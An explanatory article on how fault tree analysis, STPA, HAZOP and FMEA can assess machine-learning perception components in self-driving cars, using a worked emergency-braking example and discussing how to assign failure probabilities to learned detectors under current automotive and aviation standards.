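# Assessing machine-learning perception and planning components within fault tree analysis and STPA

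## Fault trees, STPA and the learned parts of an autonomous system

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm, ideally early enough to change the design. Fault tree analysis (FTA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are two established methods. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates FTA to 1961, when engineers used it to look for faults in a missile launch control system. STPA is newer, and its developers had software-heavy systems in mind. Engineers now apply both methods to systems that contain machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems, most often to road vehicles.

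The results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe safety cases as a way to organise the arguments and evidence from safety analysis and reliability modelling. A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, and the rest of the case has to show that the developers have dealt with those hazards.

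### From sensor to brake

A conventional self-driving car splits driving into a sequence of tasks. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data. A perception module uses this data to identify objects, lanes and drivable road, and to estimate the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path and speed, and a control module converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, call this the dominant design of more than two decades.

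An error early in the chain becomes input to every later module. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light, which can lead to a wrong path and then a collision. Later modules have little to check the error against, because an object detector typically passes on only a box around each object and a label such as "pedestrian".

Perception is usually a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and planning increasingly is too. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network running from camera image to vehicle controls. Such systems are called "end-to-end", though many still have recognisable stages inside. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*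 (2026) links the name to training the stages together towards the final driving behaviour.

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train a pedestrian detector, developers collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them and run the images through the model. An algorithm compares the output with the marks and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, and no one writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers can train a planner the same way on recordings of human driving, using the driver's steering and braking as the correct output. Often they then run the planner in simulation, where an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Developers then evaluate the model, install it and often gather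 data in service to train the next version.

All of this assumes an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend the system to work. When Waymo started its robotaxi service in Austin in March 2025, it limited its cars to a bounded area, which it enlarged as operating data confirmed how they performed there. Leaving the domain is itself a source of hazards. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, lists it alongside broken parts among the causes that analysts of automated driving have to consider.

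This section uses one invented example for both methods. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted or has reacted too slowly. Suppose a car has such a system, designed for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain. It has a camera with a learned pedestrian detector, a radar with its own processing, a controller that commands braking if either sensor reports a pedestrian in the car's path, and an actuator that applies the brakes.

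### The fault tree

FTA works backwards from a single bad outcome, the top event. The analyst writes down what could directly bring it about, then what could bring about each of those causes, and stops at basic events, which the tree does not break down any further. Logic gates join the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to occur together. For the braking system the tree is short:

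- **Top event:** the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path (OR)
  - The brake actuator fails: 10⁻⁶ per demand
  - Both sensing channels miss the pedestrian (AND)
    - The camera detector misses the pedestrian: ______
    - The radar misses the pedestrian: the radar maker's figure

A demand is an occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car needs to brake. A miss here is any failure to report the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The definition must cover late reports because, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) points out, a fault tree treats every outcome as binary. A detector that reports the pedestrian half a second late must therefore count as either a success or a failure.

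Analysts can learn from the tree before assigning any probabilities by reducing it to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the actuator failure and the other containing the camera and radar failures. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so the actuator deserves a designer's attention whatever its probability of failure.

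To quantify the tree, the analyst combines probabilities at each gate. For the AND gate, the probability that both channels miss is

$$P_{\text{both}} = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{radar misses, given that the camera has missed}).$$

If the actuator fails independently of the sensors, the OR gate then gives

$$P_{\text{no braking}} = 1-(1-10^{-6})(1-P_{\text{both}}) \approx 10^{-6}+P_{\text{both}}.$$

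Using the radar's ordinary miss rate would simplify the first formula, but this is valid only if the camera and radar miss independently. NASA warns that a common cause can defeat redundancy, such as when a single manufacturing defect disables identical valves. A camera and a radar are less alike than two such valves, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may be invisible to both until it is too late.

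Without a failure probability for the camera, the fault tree still gives a range for the system's failure probability. A perfect camera would leave only the actuator's failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If the camera always missed, the car would rely on its radar, and if the radar missed, say, one pedestrian in a hundred, the car would fail to brake on about one demand in a hundred. The camera's failure probability determines where the system falls within this range.

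For physical parts, engineers have standard ways to fill in such an entry. Jahanian analyses an industrial protection system with two identical valves, each of which fails at a rate of 1.5 per million hours and is tested once a year. A broken valve can go unnoticed until the next test, so the average probability over the year that a given valve is out of action is about 0.0066. Multiplying the figures for the two valves gives a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ that both are out of action. This is about 95% of the failure probability of the whole system, so the calculation also shows which parts are most worth improving. It treats the valves as independent, an assumption that NASA's valve example calls into question. A correctly running detector has no wear-out rate to look up. Even for ordinary software, VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German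 car industry association, notes that reliable failure statistics are usually unobtainable.

Each tree also covers only its own top event, so hard braking with no pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind needs a separate tree. In that tree, the camera and radar channels meet at an OR gate. The controller acts on a report from either channel, so one false report is enough to cause the braking. The arrangement that protects the pedestrian therefore makes needless braking more likely.

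### HAZOP and FMEA

A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst thought of and judged realistic. Two older methods help analysts think of faults. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry, a team combines each function of the system with a fixed set of guidewords. Hawkins reproduces one set for perception, which consists of "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". For the pedestrian detector, "no" means that it fails to report a pedestrian, "non-existent" means that it reports a pedestrian who is not there, and "too large" might mean that it overestimates the distance. The team then records the causes, consequences and existing protections for each deviation. HAZOP does not assess how large the risk is.

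Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of a part to its consequences. The team lists the system's elements and their functions, writes down how each function could fail, and traces the effects. It then scores each failure for severity, frequency and how likely existing checks are to catch it, and uses the scores to decide what to fix first. An FMEA of the braking system would have a row for "detector does not report pedestrian" with a high severity score, and someone would have to supply the occurrence score.

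### STPA

STPA rests on a different account of why accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that components can cause an accident through their interactions even when each one meets its requirements. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors produced a burst of false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers could have expected. Nothing had broken, but the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA therefore uses four steps to look for commands that would be dangerous in a given situation, whatever their cause.

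**Define the purpose of the analysis.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case environmental conditions. For the braking system, the loss is injury to a person and the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian.

The analyst **models the control structure** by drawing a diagram of which people and components command which others, and what information comes back. The emergency braking controller sends a brake command to the car and receives reports from the camera detector and the radar. It uses these reports to maintain a process model, its internal record of the state of the world, which in this case is whether the path is clear. A full diagram would also include the driver.

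**Identify unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because it is given, withheld, mistimed or held for the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas describe these four types as provably complete. The analyst goes through them for each command:

| Type | The brake command |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Brake not commanded when a pedestrian is in the path |
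| Given | Brake command comes when the path is clear and a lorry is close behind |
| Mistimed | Brake command comes too late for the car to stop before the pedestrian |
| Wrong duration | Brake command ends while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the actual conditions and leave out anything the controller has wrongly recorded. For example, "Brake not commanded when the detector has missed a pedestrian" would be a mistake at this stage because it mixes the dangerous behaviour with one of its possible causes, which may lead the analyst to overlook the others.

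**Identify loss scenarios.** A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action could occur, or why the car might not carry out a safe command. In one scenario for the braking system, the controller commands braking but the actuator does not respond, which is the 10⁻⁶ event from the fault tree. In another, a pedestrian is in the path, but the camera detector misses the pedestrian and the radar reports nothing. The process model then shows a clear path, so the controller, working as designed, sends no command.

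Practitioners find the last step of STPA, building scenarios, the hardest. Hawkins writes that it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) has since proposed a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck.

The output can also be very large. Hawkins summarises work by Becker and colleagues, who applied both HAZOP and STPA to an automated lane-centring system. HAZOP, using seven guidewords on 24 functions, produced 113 hazardous malfunctions, while STPA produced over 1,000 causal factors. These counts give an idea of the reviewing work involved, but they measure different things, so they do not show that STPA found nine times as many problems. Leveson and Thomas, who have an interest in the matter, report that STPA takes much less time and money than the traditional methods,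 but VDA's guide says that documenting it takes much longer.

Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, in which the analyst records every possible unsafe command, however rare, and derives a requirement to prevent it. STPA does not produce a probability, so an engineer who wants a numerical risk rating has to add another method. VDA's guide suggests FMEA.

The handbook requires a loss scenario to explain why the controller received wrong information. In its main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes stay off after landing because the controller has no indication of touchdown. Possible reasons include wheels skimming over a wet runway, a delay in filtering the wheel-speed signal and a failed sensor, each of which gives an engineer something to work on. The pedestrian scenario has similar possible reasons, such as a dirty lens, a broken cable or the parked van. But the trained model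 may also output no pedestrian when the lens is clean, the camera works and the pedestrian is in plain view. The analyst can record this as a loss scenario, just as the fault tree has a line for it with an empty space at the end, but both analyses stop at the statement that the detector may be wrong.

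## Why a hazard analysis cannot judge a learned component by itself

The camera's entry in the braking tree is still blank. Suppose again that the radar misses one pedestrian in a hundred and, for now, that its misses are independent of the camera's. The top event then depends on the blank as follows:

| Camera misses | Camera and radar both miss | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pedestrian in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
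| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

Replacing a camera that misses one pedestrian in a hundred with one that misses one in ten thousand makes the car about fifty times less likely to fail. A further hundredfold improvement only halves the remaining risk, because the actuator now accounts for nearly all of it. These comparisons are useful to a designer, but FTA cannot show which row describes the camera on the car. The independence assumption needs outside evidence too. If the radar misses half of the pedestrians the camera misses, the figure in the first row rises to 5 × 10⁻³, about fifty times worse.

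### Allocated and measured rates

Engineers can allocate or measure the failure rate that a fault tree needs for a component. To allocate it, they decide how often the car may fail to brake and divide this allowance among its components. To measure it, they test the component. Either number can go in the same place in the tree, but an allocated number is only a target.

In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) allocate failure rates that a reader could easily mistake for measurements. Their fault tree has a collision as its top event and 29 basic events, ranging from lidar failure and misclassified objects to bad weather. They assume a limit of 100 failures per billion hours, which they associate with ASIL B, the second lowest of the four safety ratings that car makers give to electronic functions. They then assign failure rates to the basic events at random, subject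 to this total. To adjust the rates, they convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that lets an analyst reason backwards from a collision to its likely causes.

The output is a table of precise-looking figures, such as 6.46 ± 0.92 failures per billion hours for not detecting an object. No data about any real detector went into them. Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception contributes most to collision risk, with 46.06 of the 100 failures. (They print 40.06 in one place, but only 46.06 brings the total to 100.) This conclusion mostly reflects how many events they divided perception into. In their tree, 18 basic events can each cause a collision alone, and eight of those are perception errors, so sharing the 100 failures equally among the 18 would give perception about 44.

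Dai and Kantarci offer the figures to designers as targets, and the targets are demanding. A rate of 6.46 per billion hours permits one undetected object in about 155 million hours. A camera taking ten images a second would take more than five trillion in that time. Finding out whether a detector meets this target requires testing it.

### Why hardware failure rates do not transfer

To turn a rate into a probability, Dai and Kantarci use the same formula for a broken brake and a misclassified object:

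$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda t},$$

where λ is the failure rate and t is 10,000 hours of operation. The formula treats failure as something that arrives at random as time passes. This is reasonable for Jahanian's valves. Valves of the same design fail at different times, so an engineer can count the failures across many of them and divide by the hours in service. It is a poor fit for some of Dai and Kantarci's other events. Their table has weather occurring as a failure 4.48 times per billion hours, yet the braking car meets rain as a normal part of its work.

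A trained network is a poor fit as well. Once developers have fixed its parameters, it is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output, however long the network has been in use. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes of computers in general that they "do not wear out or randomly stop working". New images expose a detector's errors, and hours matter only because they bring new images. A car parked in front of a blank wall for a year adds 8,760 hours to its record but almost no evidence of how it handles pedestrians.

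Replacement and redundancy, the usual remedies for hardware failure, don't correct a network's errors either. Reinstalling the network restores the same error. A second valve in parallel protects against the random failure of the first, but a second copy of the network, given the same image, will miss the same pedestrian. The computer that runs the network can still break, and that event belongs on a separate line of the fault tree, with an ordinary hardware failure rate.

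A learned component can cause harm when nothing has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the feature switches on and the driver lets go where the car still needs manual steering. The cause is a performance insufficiency, a limit of a component that creates a hazard even though the component works as built. Maintenance records would not show it, so an engineer cannot get its frequency from failure statistics.

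### Why STPA leaves probabilities out

STPA can represent a performance insufficiency because a loss scenario does not require anything to fail, but it deliberately gives no frequency for one. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas argue that an analyst can calculate the probability of a failure event only if the event is stochastic, meaning that a probability distribution describes its average behaviour even though nobody can predict it precisely. They write that software and humans do not satisfy this assumption.

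Leveson and Thomas also distrust the likelihood estimates that analysts make in practice. Early in a project, analysts have no detailed design from which to estimate likelihood, and in a software-intensive system the likelihood remains unknowable later. Historical data help little when the new system differs much from the old ones, and psychologists have found that people judge the likelihood of unusual events badly. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts on real projects often dismiss a hazard as marginal or extremely unlikely when they could use STPA to find a plausible way for it to happen.

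In one of their examples, engineers at a chemical company determined in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and put the chance of its contributing to an accident at zero. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The designers of a later plant still treated it as inert, and that plant also had a serious accident. In another example, a manufacturer calculated that the cells of an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

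Leveson and Thomas add that wanting a number can damage the analysis itself. An analyst who needs a probability for the top event has a reason to leave out causes that cannot be given one. As evidence, they cite the fault tree that engineers drew for TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The engineers wanted the tree to be complete and did not restrict it to events they could quantify. It was the most complete fault tree that one of the handbook's authors had seen in 35 years of safety engineering.

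Instead of probabilities, they want requirements that are "functional but not probabilistic". For example, they derive a requirement that an aircraft's brake controller must never command braking before touchdown. They contrast this with an aviation requirement that limits total loss of wheel braking to fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. They accept that such a requirement may have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure probabilities, but argue that nobody can ensure that a software-intensive system meets it. Leveson has since redefined risk in terms of how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, rather than the probability of failures.

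This is a persuasive warning against guesswork, and an assessor should not drop a scenario because its estimated probability is low. It is less persuasive as a case against all probabilities. The battery example concerns a bad estimate for hardware, so it has no special bearing on software. Functional requirements are also difficult to apply to a learned detector. For the braking car, the natural requirement is that the detector report every pedestrian in the path in time for the car to stop. A detector trained on a finite set of images will probably break this requirement sometimes, and so will its competitors. STPA can still improve the design, for instance by leading the engineers to add the radar or lower the speed limit. But to choose between two detectors, or to decide whether the camera and radar together are good enough, the engineers need to know how many pedestrians each option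 misses.

### Can a learned component have a failure probability?

Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation has long handled hardware and software differently. Analysts set an upper limit on the probability of each dangerous failure according to its severity. For a failure that would only slightly reduce an aircraft's safety margins, the limit is one in a thousand flight hours. Analysts then divide each limit among the hardware parts, often with a fault tree. Software gets no share of the limit, and the recommended fault trees leave out software errors. Software developers instead receive a development assurance level, which rises with the severity of the consequences and determines how rigorously they must look for and correct mistakes.

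The practice makes sense if a careful developer can find and remove software errors. It makes less sense for a pedestrian detector, because no line of code contains the error and retraining the network to correct its output on one image can change its output on others. A detector therefore goes into service with errors that everyone expects but nobody has individually located.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, accepts that a fixed network is deterministic. He finds the randomness in its inputs. Let f be the network, x an input, y the correct answer for that input, and Pr(x) the relative frequency with which x occurs in use. Then the probability of failure is

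$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where the indicator **1**_f(x) equals 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In words, one adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. The result is the error rate per input, the probability that the component is wrong on an input drawn from its operational profile. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component will meet in use.

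A toy case shows the formula at work. Imagine a pedestrian detector that can only ever receive four images:

| Image | Probability in use | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | Right |
| Wet day | 0.20 | Right |
| Dry night | 0.08 | Right |
| Wet night | 0.02 | Wrong |

The detector's error rate is 0.02, even though the detector is deterministic and always gives the same answer for the same image. The rate depends on which images the detector receives. If the car moves to a city where wet nights supply a tenth of the images, the error rate rises to 0.10 with no change to the network.

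This answers Leveson and Thomas's objection under their own definition, provided that the stream of inputs has a stable distribution. Pai proves that, for a detector with a yes-or-no output, the quantity equals the generalisation error used in machine learning when every mistake counts equally. The formula would also work for conventional software. It is useful for learned components because their developers cannot remove the remaining errors individually and so need some way to say how many remain.

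### What an assessor must know about Pr(x)

Nobody can write down Pr(x) for a street camera, because there are too many possible images to list. Pai acknowledges that the distribution may not be exactly known, in which case developers cannot determine the true error rate and have to estimate it from test data. To do so, they need a way to draw inputs from the distribution, but they don't need to know all of it. The sample has to be representative of the streets, weather and people that the car will encounter, and developers cannot establish that it is by inspecting the network.

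The distribution also has to match the event in the fault tree. The blank in the braking tree is a rate per demand. Suppose one camera image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian in the car's path, and the detector never reports anything. Its error rate over all images is only 10⁻⁴. An analyst who copied this figure into the tree would calculate that the car fails to brake on 2 × 10⁻⁶ of demands, but it would actually fail on about one in a hundred. Pr(x) must therefore describe only images taken during demands. Pai applies the same restriction to an aircraft system that looks for no-entry signs, counting misses only when a sign is present.

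One demand on a detector, such as detecting a pedestrian as the car approaches, spans many images, so the detector's error rate per image is not its probability of failure on demand. Those images look nearly alike, and a network with no memory of earlier images will tend to repeat its mistake. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in one image in ten. It would miss ten images in a row once in 10 billion attempts if its misses were independent, but once in ten attempts if the images were practically identical. Pai concedes that successive images are not independent. He assumes independence when setting a target for the detector, but says that engineers may not assume it when they test whether the detector meets that target.

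Pr(x) can also change after the tests, such as when a city repaints its crossings, pedestrians start wearing winter coats, or a new kind of scooter becomes popular. Pai treats the error rate as constant only while the inputs keep the same distribution, and relies on a careful description of the operational design domain to limit the problem. Leveson and Thomas recommend that developers record the assumptions behind a design and check them in service. The TCAS engineers, for example, assumed a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for the next 20 years. An operational profile is the same type of assumption, so the recommendation suits this case well, even though Leveson and Thomas devised it for an approach without probabilities.

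The formula is hardest to apply to deliberate attacks. Pai's example assumes that no images have been manipulated. An attacker chooses inputs because the detector gets them wrong, and can choose new ones after an update, so a frequency measured in ordinary traffic has little bearing on these inputs.

A learned component can thus have a failure probability, but only for a particular place, period and type of demand. The objection in the *STPA Handbook* still applies in a narrower form. Until someone has sampled the conditions of use, any failure probability for the detector is a guess, and the fault tree calculation is the same for a guess as for a measurement.

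### What the standards require

Car makers work with three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm compared them in February 2026. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avoid harm). The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or the label "quality management" (QM) if the event falls below the scale. ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 complements the other two and applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model.

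The choice of standard can determine whether anyone examines a learned component's errors. Abbaspour and colleagues applied ISO 26262 to the hazard that the hands-off driving feature switches on unintentionally, and rated it QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk from the same hazard, because it could cause severe injury and the driver can normally, but not always, regain control. A team that stopped at the QM rating would not have made this assessment.

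Of the three, ISO 21448 leads most directly to an error rate. Developers choose a criterion for acceptable risk, such as the automated function being no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They break this into measurable targets for particular classes of scenario and test against them in simulation, on a track or on the road. But the criterion may be qualitative, so developers can comply without quantifying the pedestrian detector's error rate.

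In aviation, the division between hardware and software rests on older guides. ARP4761A (December 2023) sets out the safety assessment process and its probability limits. DO-178C (2011) governs airborne software and, as Pai notes, deliberately avoids failure probabilities. A joint committee has been working on guidance for machine learning since 2019. It combines G-34, from the engineering standards body SAE International, with WG-114, from EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of why developers could not rely on the existing standards.

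The committee's main standard, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, is late. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, and a presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers often use for planners, has a target of June 2027.

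The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along, but much of its material is also provisional. EASA published a second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and proposed a third issue of the guidance on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed third issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA expects the evidence about an AI system to have a clear link to the aviation safety assessment, but how to make that link is less settled. Pai points out that the 2024 guidance proposed to relate probability limits to a model's measured performance, but did not explain how to derive one from the other.

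An assessor in late 2026 can therefore cite the standards when asking how often a learned component errs. The standards do not specify an acceptable error rate for the camera in the braking tree, and the assessor still has to choose a method for determining the actual rate.

### Which errors, how often and with what effect

To judge a learned component, a hazard analysis needs information on which errors the component can make, how often it makes them and what effect they have. A secondary assessment method is a separate method that supplies some or all of this information.

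The braking tree has a single line for a missed pedestrian. A detector might also place the pedestrian two metres too far to the left, report two people as one, or lose track of someone for half a second behind a lamp post. An analyst who has not listed these errors cannot put them in a tree or a loss scenario, and a tester will not know to count them.

Each listed error then needs a rate, which for this car means a rate on images from demands within its operational design domain. A rate from sunny motorways would be of little use, however many images it was based on.

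Finally, the indicator in Pai's formula gives every wrong answer the value 1, although the errors differ greatly in their effect on the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images. If the detector misses a distant pedestrian in one image and finds them in the next, the car has 1.4 metres less in which to brake and still stops in time. If it misses the same pedestrian in every image until the car is eight metres away, even full braking on a dry road will not prevent a collision.

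## Listing the ways a learned component can go wrong

The analyst makes the braking tree's single line for the camera useful to a tester by splitting it into failure modes, the ways the component's output can differ from what the rest of the car needs. A tester can observe a failure mode by comparing the output with the real scene, without knowing what happened inside the network.

### Six failure modes of a detector

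The table below gives six failure modes for the pedestrian detector, each with a rule that a tester could apply. The thresholds are illustrative and suit a car that travels at 50 km/h on a dry road, needs about 12 metres to stop, and starts braking when the detector places a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The distances would need to be longer in rain.

| Failure mode | Test rule | Unsafe brake command that can follow |
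|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The detector never reports anything where the pedestrian is | Withheld |
| False object | It reports a pedestrian with nobody within two metres of that spot | Given when the path is clear |
| Wrong class | It reports an object in the right place but labels the pedestrian as something else | Withheld |
| Wrong position or size | It overestimates the distance by more than 20% | Too late |
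| Late output | Its first report comes at under 15 metres, although the pedestrian was in view earlier | Too late |
| Flicker | After its first report, it loses the pedestrian for three or more images in a row | Ends too soon |

This table includes failures that the braking tree omits. In the tree, a miss is any failure to report the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, which covers pedestrians who are missed, mislabelled or reported late. It doesn't cover wrong distances and flicker, because in both cases the detector did report the pedestrian in time. The analyst has to widen the event or add new ones to cover them. False objects belong in the separate tree for needless braking.

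The rules must also determine which category applies when an error fits more than one. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in every image has arguably both missed a person and reported a wrong class, and a tester who counts both will inflate the total. Under the rules above, this counts as a wrong class because the detector reported an object in the right place.

Late output and flicker appear only across a sequence of images, so a test set of unrelated photographs cannot reveal them. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for driving perception, defines a hazardous misperception as a sequence of errors on successive images that can cause hazardous behaviour in a particular driving scenario.

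### Guidewords for perception

A ready-made list of six failure types may not fit another component. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted HAZOP so that analysts can generate a list for any perception system. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for cases where perception's model of the world differs significantly from reality. The difference must be significant because every such model lags slightly behind the world and has limited resolution.

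They took eleven standard HAZOP guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent":

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | A pedestrian partly hidden by another |
| Less | Misses several objects | Several people missed at one crossing |
| Part of | Misses an element of the scene | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
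| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud as a crossing truck |
| More | Reports several things that are not there | An aircraft taxiing system picks up joints in the concrete as painted lines |
| Other than, instead | Wrong class | A Tesla displays the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Wrong sign | A pedestrian walking towards the car appears to walk away |
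| Early | Sooner than safety requires | Can trigger a needless response |
| Late | Later than safety requires | An Uber test car identifies a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | Comes and goes, or changes class | The same Uber car keeps reclassifying her |

The last two examples come from the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road.

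Molloy and McDermid concede that several of the guidewords overlap and might reduce to "false positive" and "false negative". More seriously, none of the ten, as they define them, covers a wrong position or size. In their own analysis they use "more" and "less" for these errors, as when a sensor reports a distance as more than it is, but they define the two words as referring to the number of objects. An analyst who followed the definitions literally could miss all such errors. The keywords in Hawkins's University of York guidance include "too large" and "too small", which would be sensible additions.

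To use the method, a team describes a driving scenario, lists each piece of information that a function relies on, and applies every guideword to it. One row of their emergency-braking analysis reads, in substance:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic emergency braking |
| Parameter | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Guideword | More |
| Deviation | The reported distance is longer than the real one |
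| Hazard | The system accepts a higher closing speed as safe |
| Situation | Motorway, A road or urban street |
| Consequence | The brake command comes too early, which may frustrate the driver |
| Causes | Broken radar, misinterpreted radar data, or a value out of range |
| Safety requirement | Not filled in |

This consequence is reversed, because a system that overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead will brake too late. The row for "less" has the opposite error, listing late braking and a possible collision as the result of underestimating the distance. Another table in the same paper, on the brake command itself, has both directions right. An engineer who sorted these rows by severity would have classed the dangerous error as a nuisance, so it is worth having a second person check each row against the physics.

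The corrected row leads to a requirement for the camera in the braking car. If the detector overestimates distance by 30%, a pedestrian it places 15 metres ahead is really 11.5 metres away, and the car needs 12 metres to stop. With a 20% overestimate, the true distance is 12.5 metres and the car just stops in time, ignoring the brakes' response time. The 20% limit in the first table comes from this calculation.

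Some rows produce simpler requirements. "Reverse" applied to distance would place the target behind a forward-facing sensor, which is impossible, so the software should detect and reject such a value. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths at least partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

The paper demonstrates the analysis on selected functions, and its authors call it a first step. They analyse one type of sensor at a time and leave common causes, such as the van that hides a pedestrian from both camera and radar, to further work. They respond to the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway by saying that such malfunctions do reach vehicles on the road.

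McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, later place this analysis between the safety case for the whole system and the one for the machine-learning component, where it turns requirements on the vehicle into requirements on perception. A companion analysis deals with decisions that would be undesirable even if the model of the world were perfect, so an analyst using both can cover perception errors with the first and planning errors with the second.

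### HILLS and the development process

Applying guidewords to the output identifies which errors testers should look for. To prevent those errors, developers also need to know their causes, many of which lie in data collection and network training. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, points out that an annex of ISO 21448 describes a need to analyse the training process.

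Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose a method called HILLS for this purpose. The analyst divides the system into three levels, splits each level into functional parts called nodes, and carries out a separate HAZOP on each level. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock using a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector. It has 11 nodes. The system level contains the user, the hardware and data transmission. The life-cycle level includes data collection, labelling and deployment, and the level inside the network has nodes for feature extraction and object detection. These rows come from their analysis:

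| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | Erratic trajectory | Camera data briefly lost | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Life cycle | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person mislabels images | Check labels against the true scene |
| Inside the network | Wrong feature extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image data | Choose a suitable type of pooling |

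Only the system level deals with equipment that can hit something, so the authors call the results at the other two levels "latent hazards". They also adapt the guidewords so that "more" and "less" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. They add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people cannot label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

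The labelling row is the most useful of the three because an assessor can turn it into a check. A second person relabels a random sample of the training images, and the team counts the disagreements. Other rows are less useful. One remedy for bad labels is to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above X, but the paper gives no value for X, which the assessor needs. Another row attributes imprecise feature extraction to too few layers and recommends adding more.

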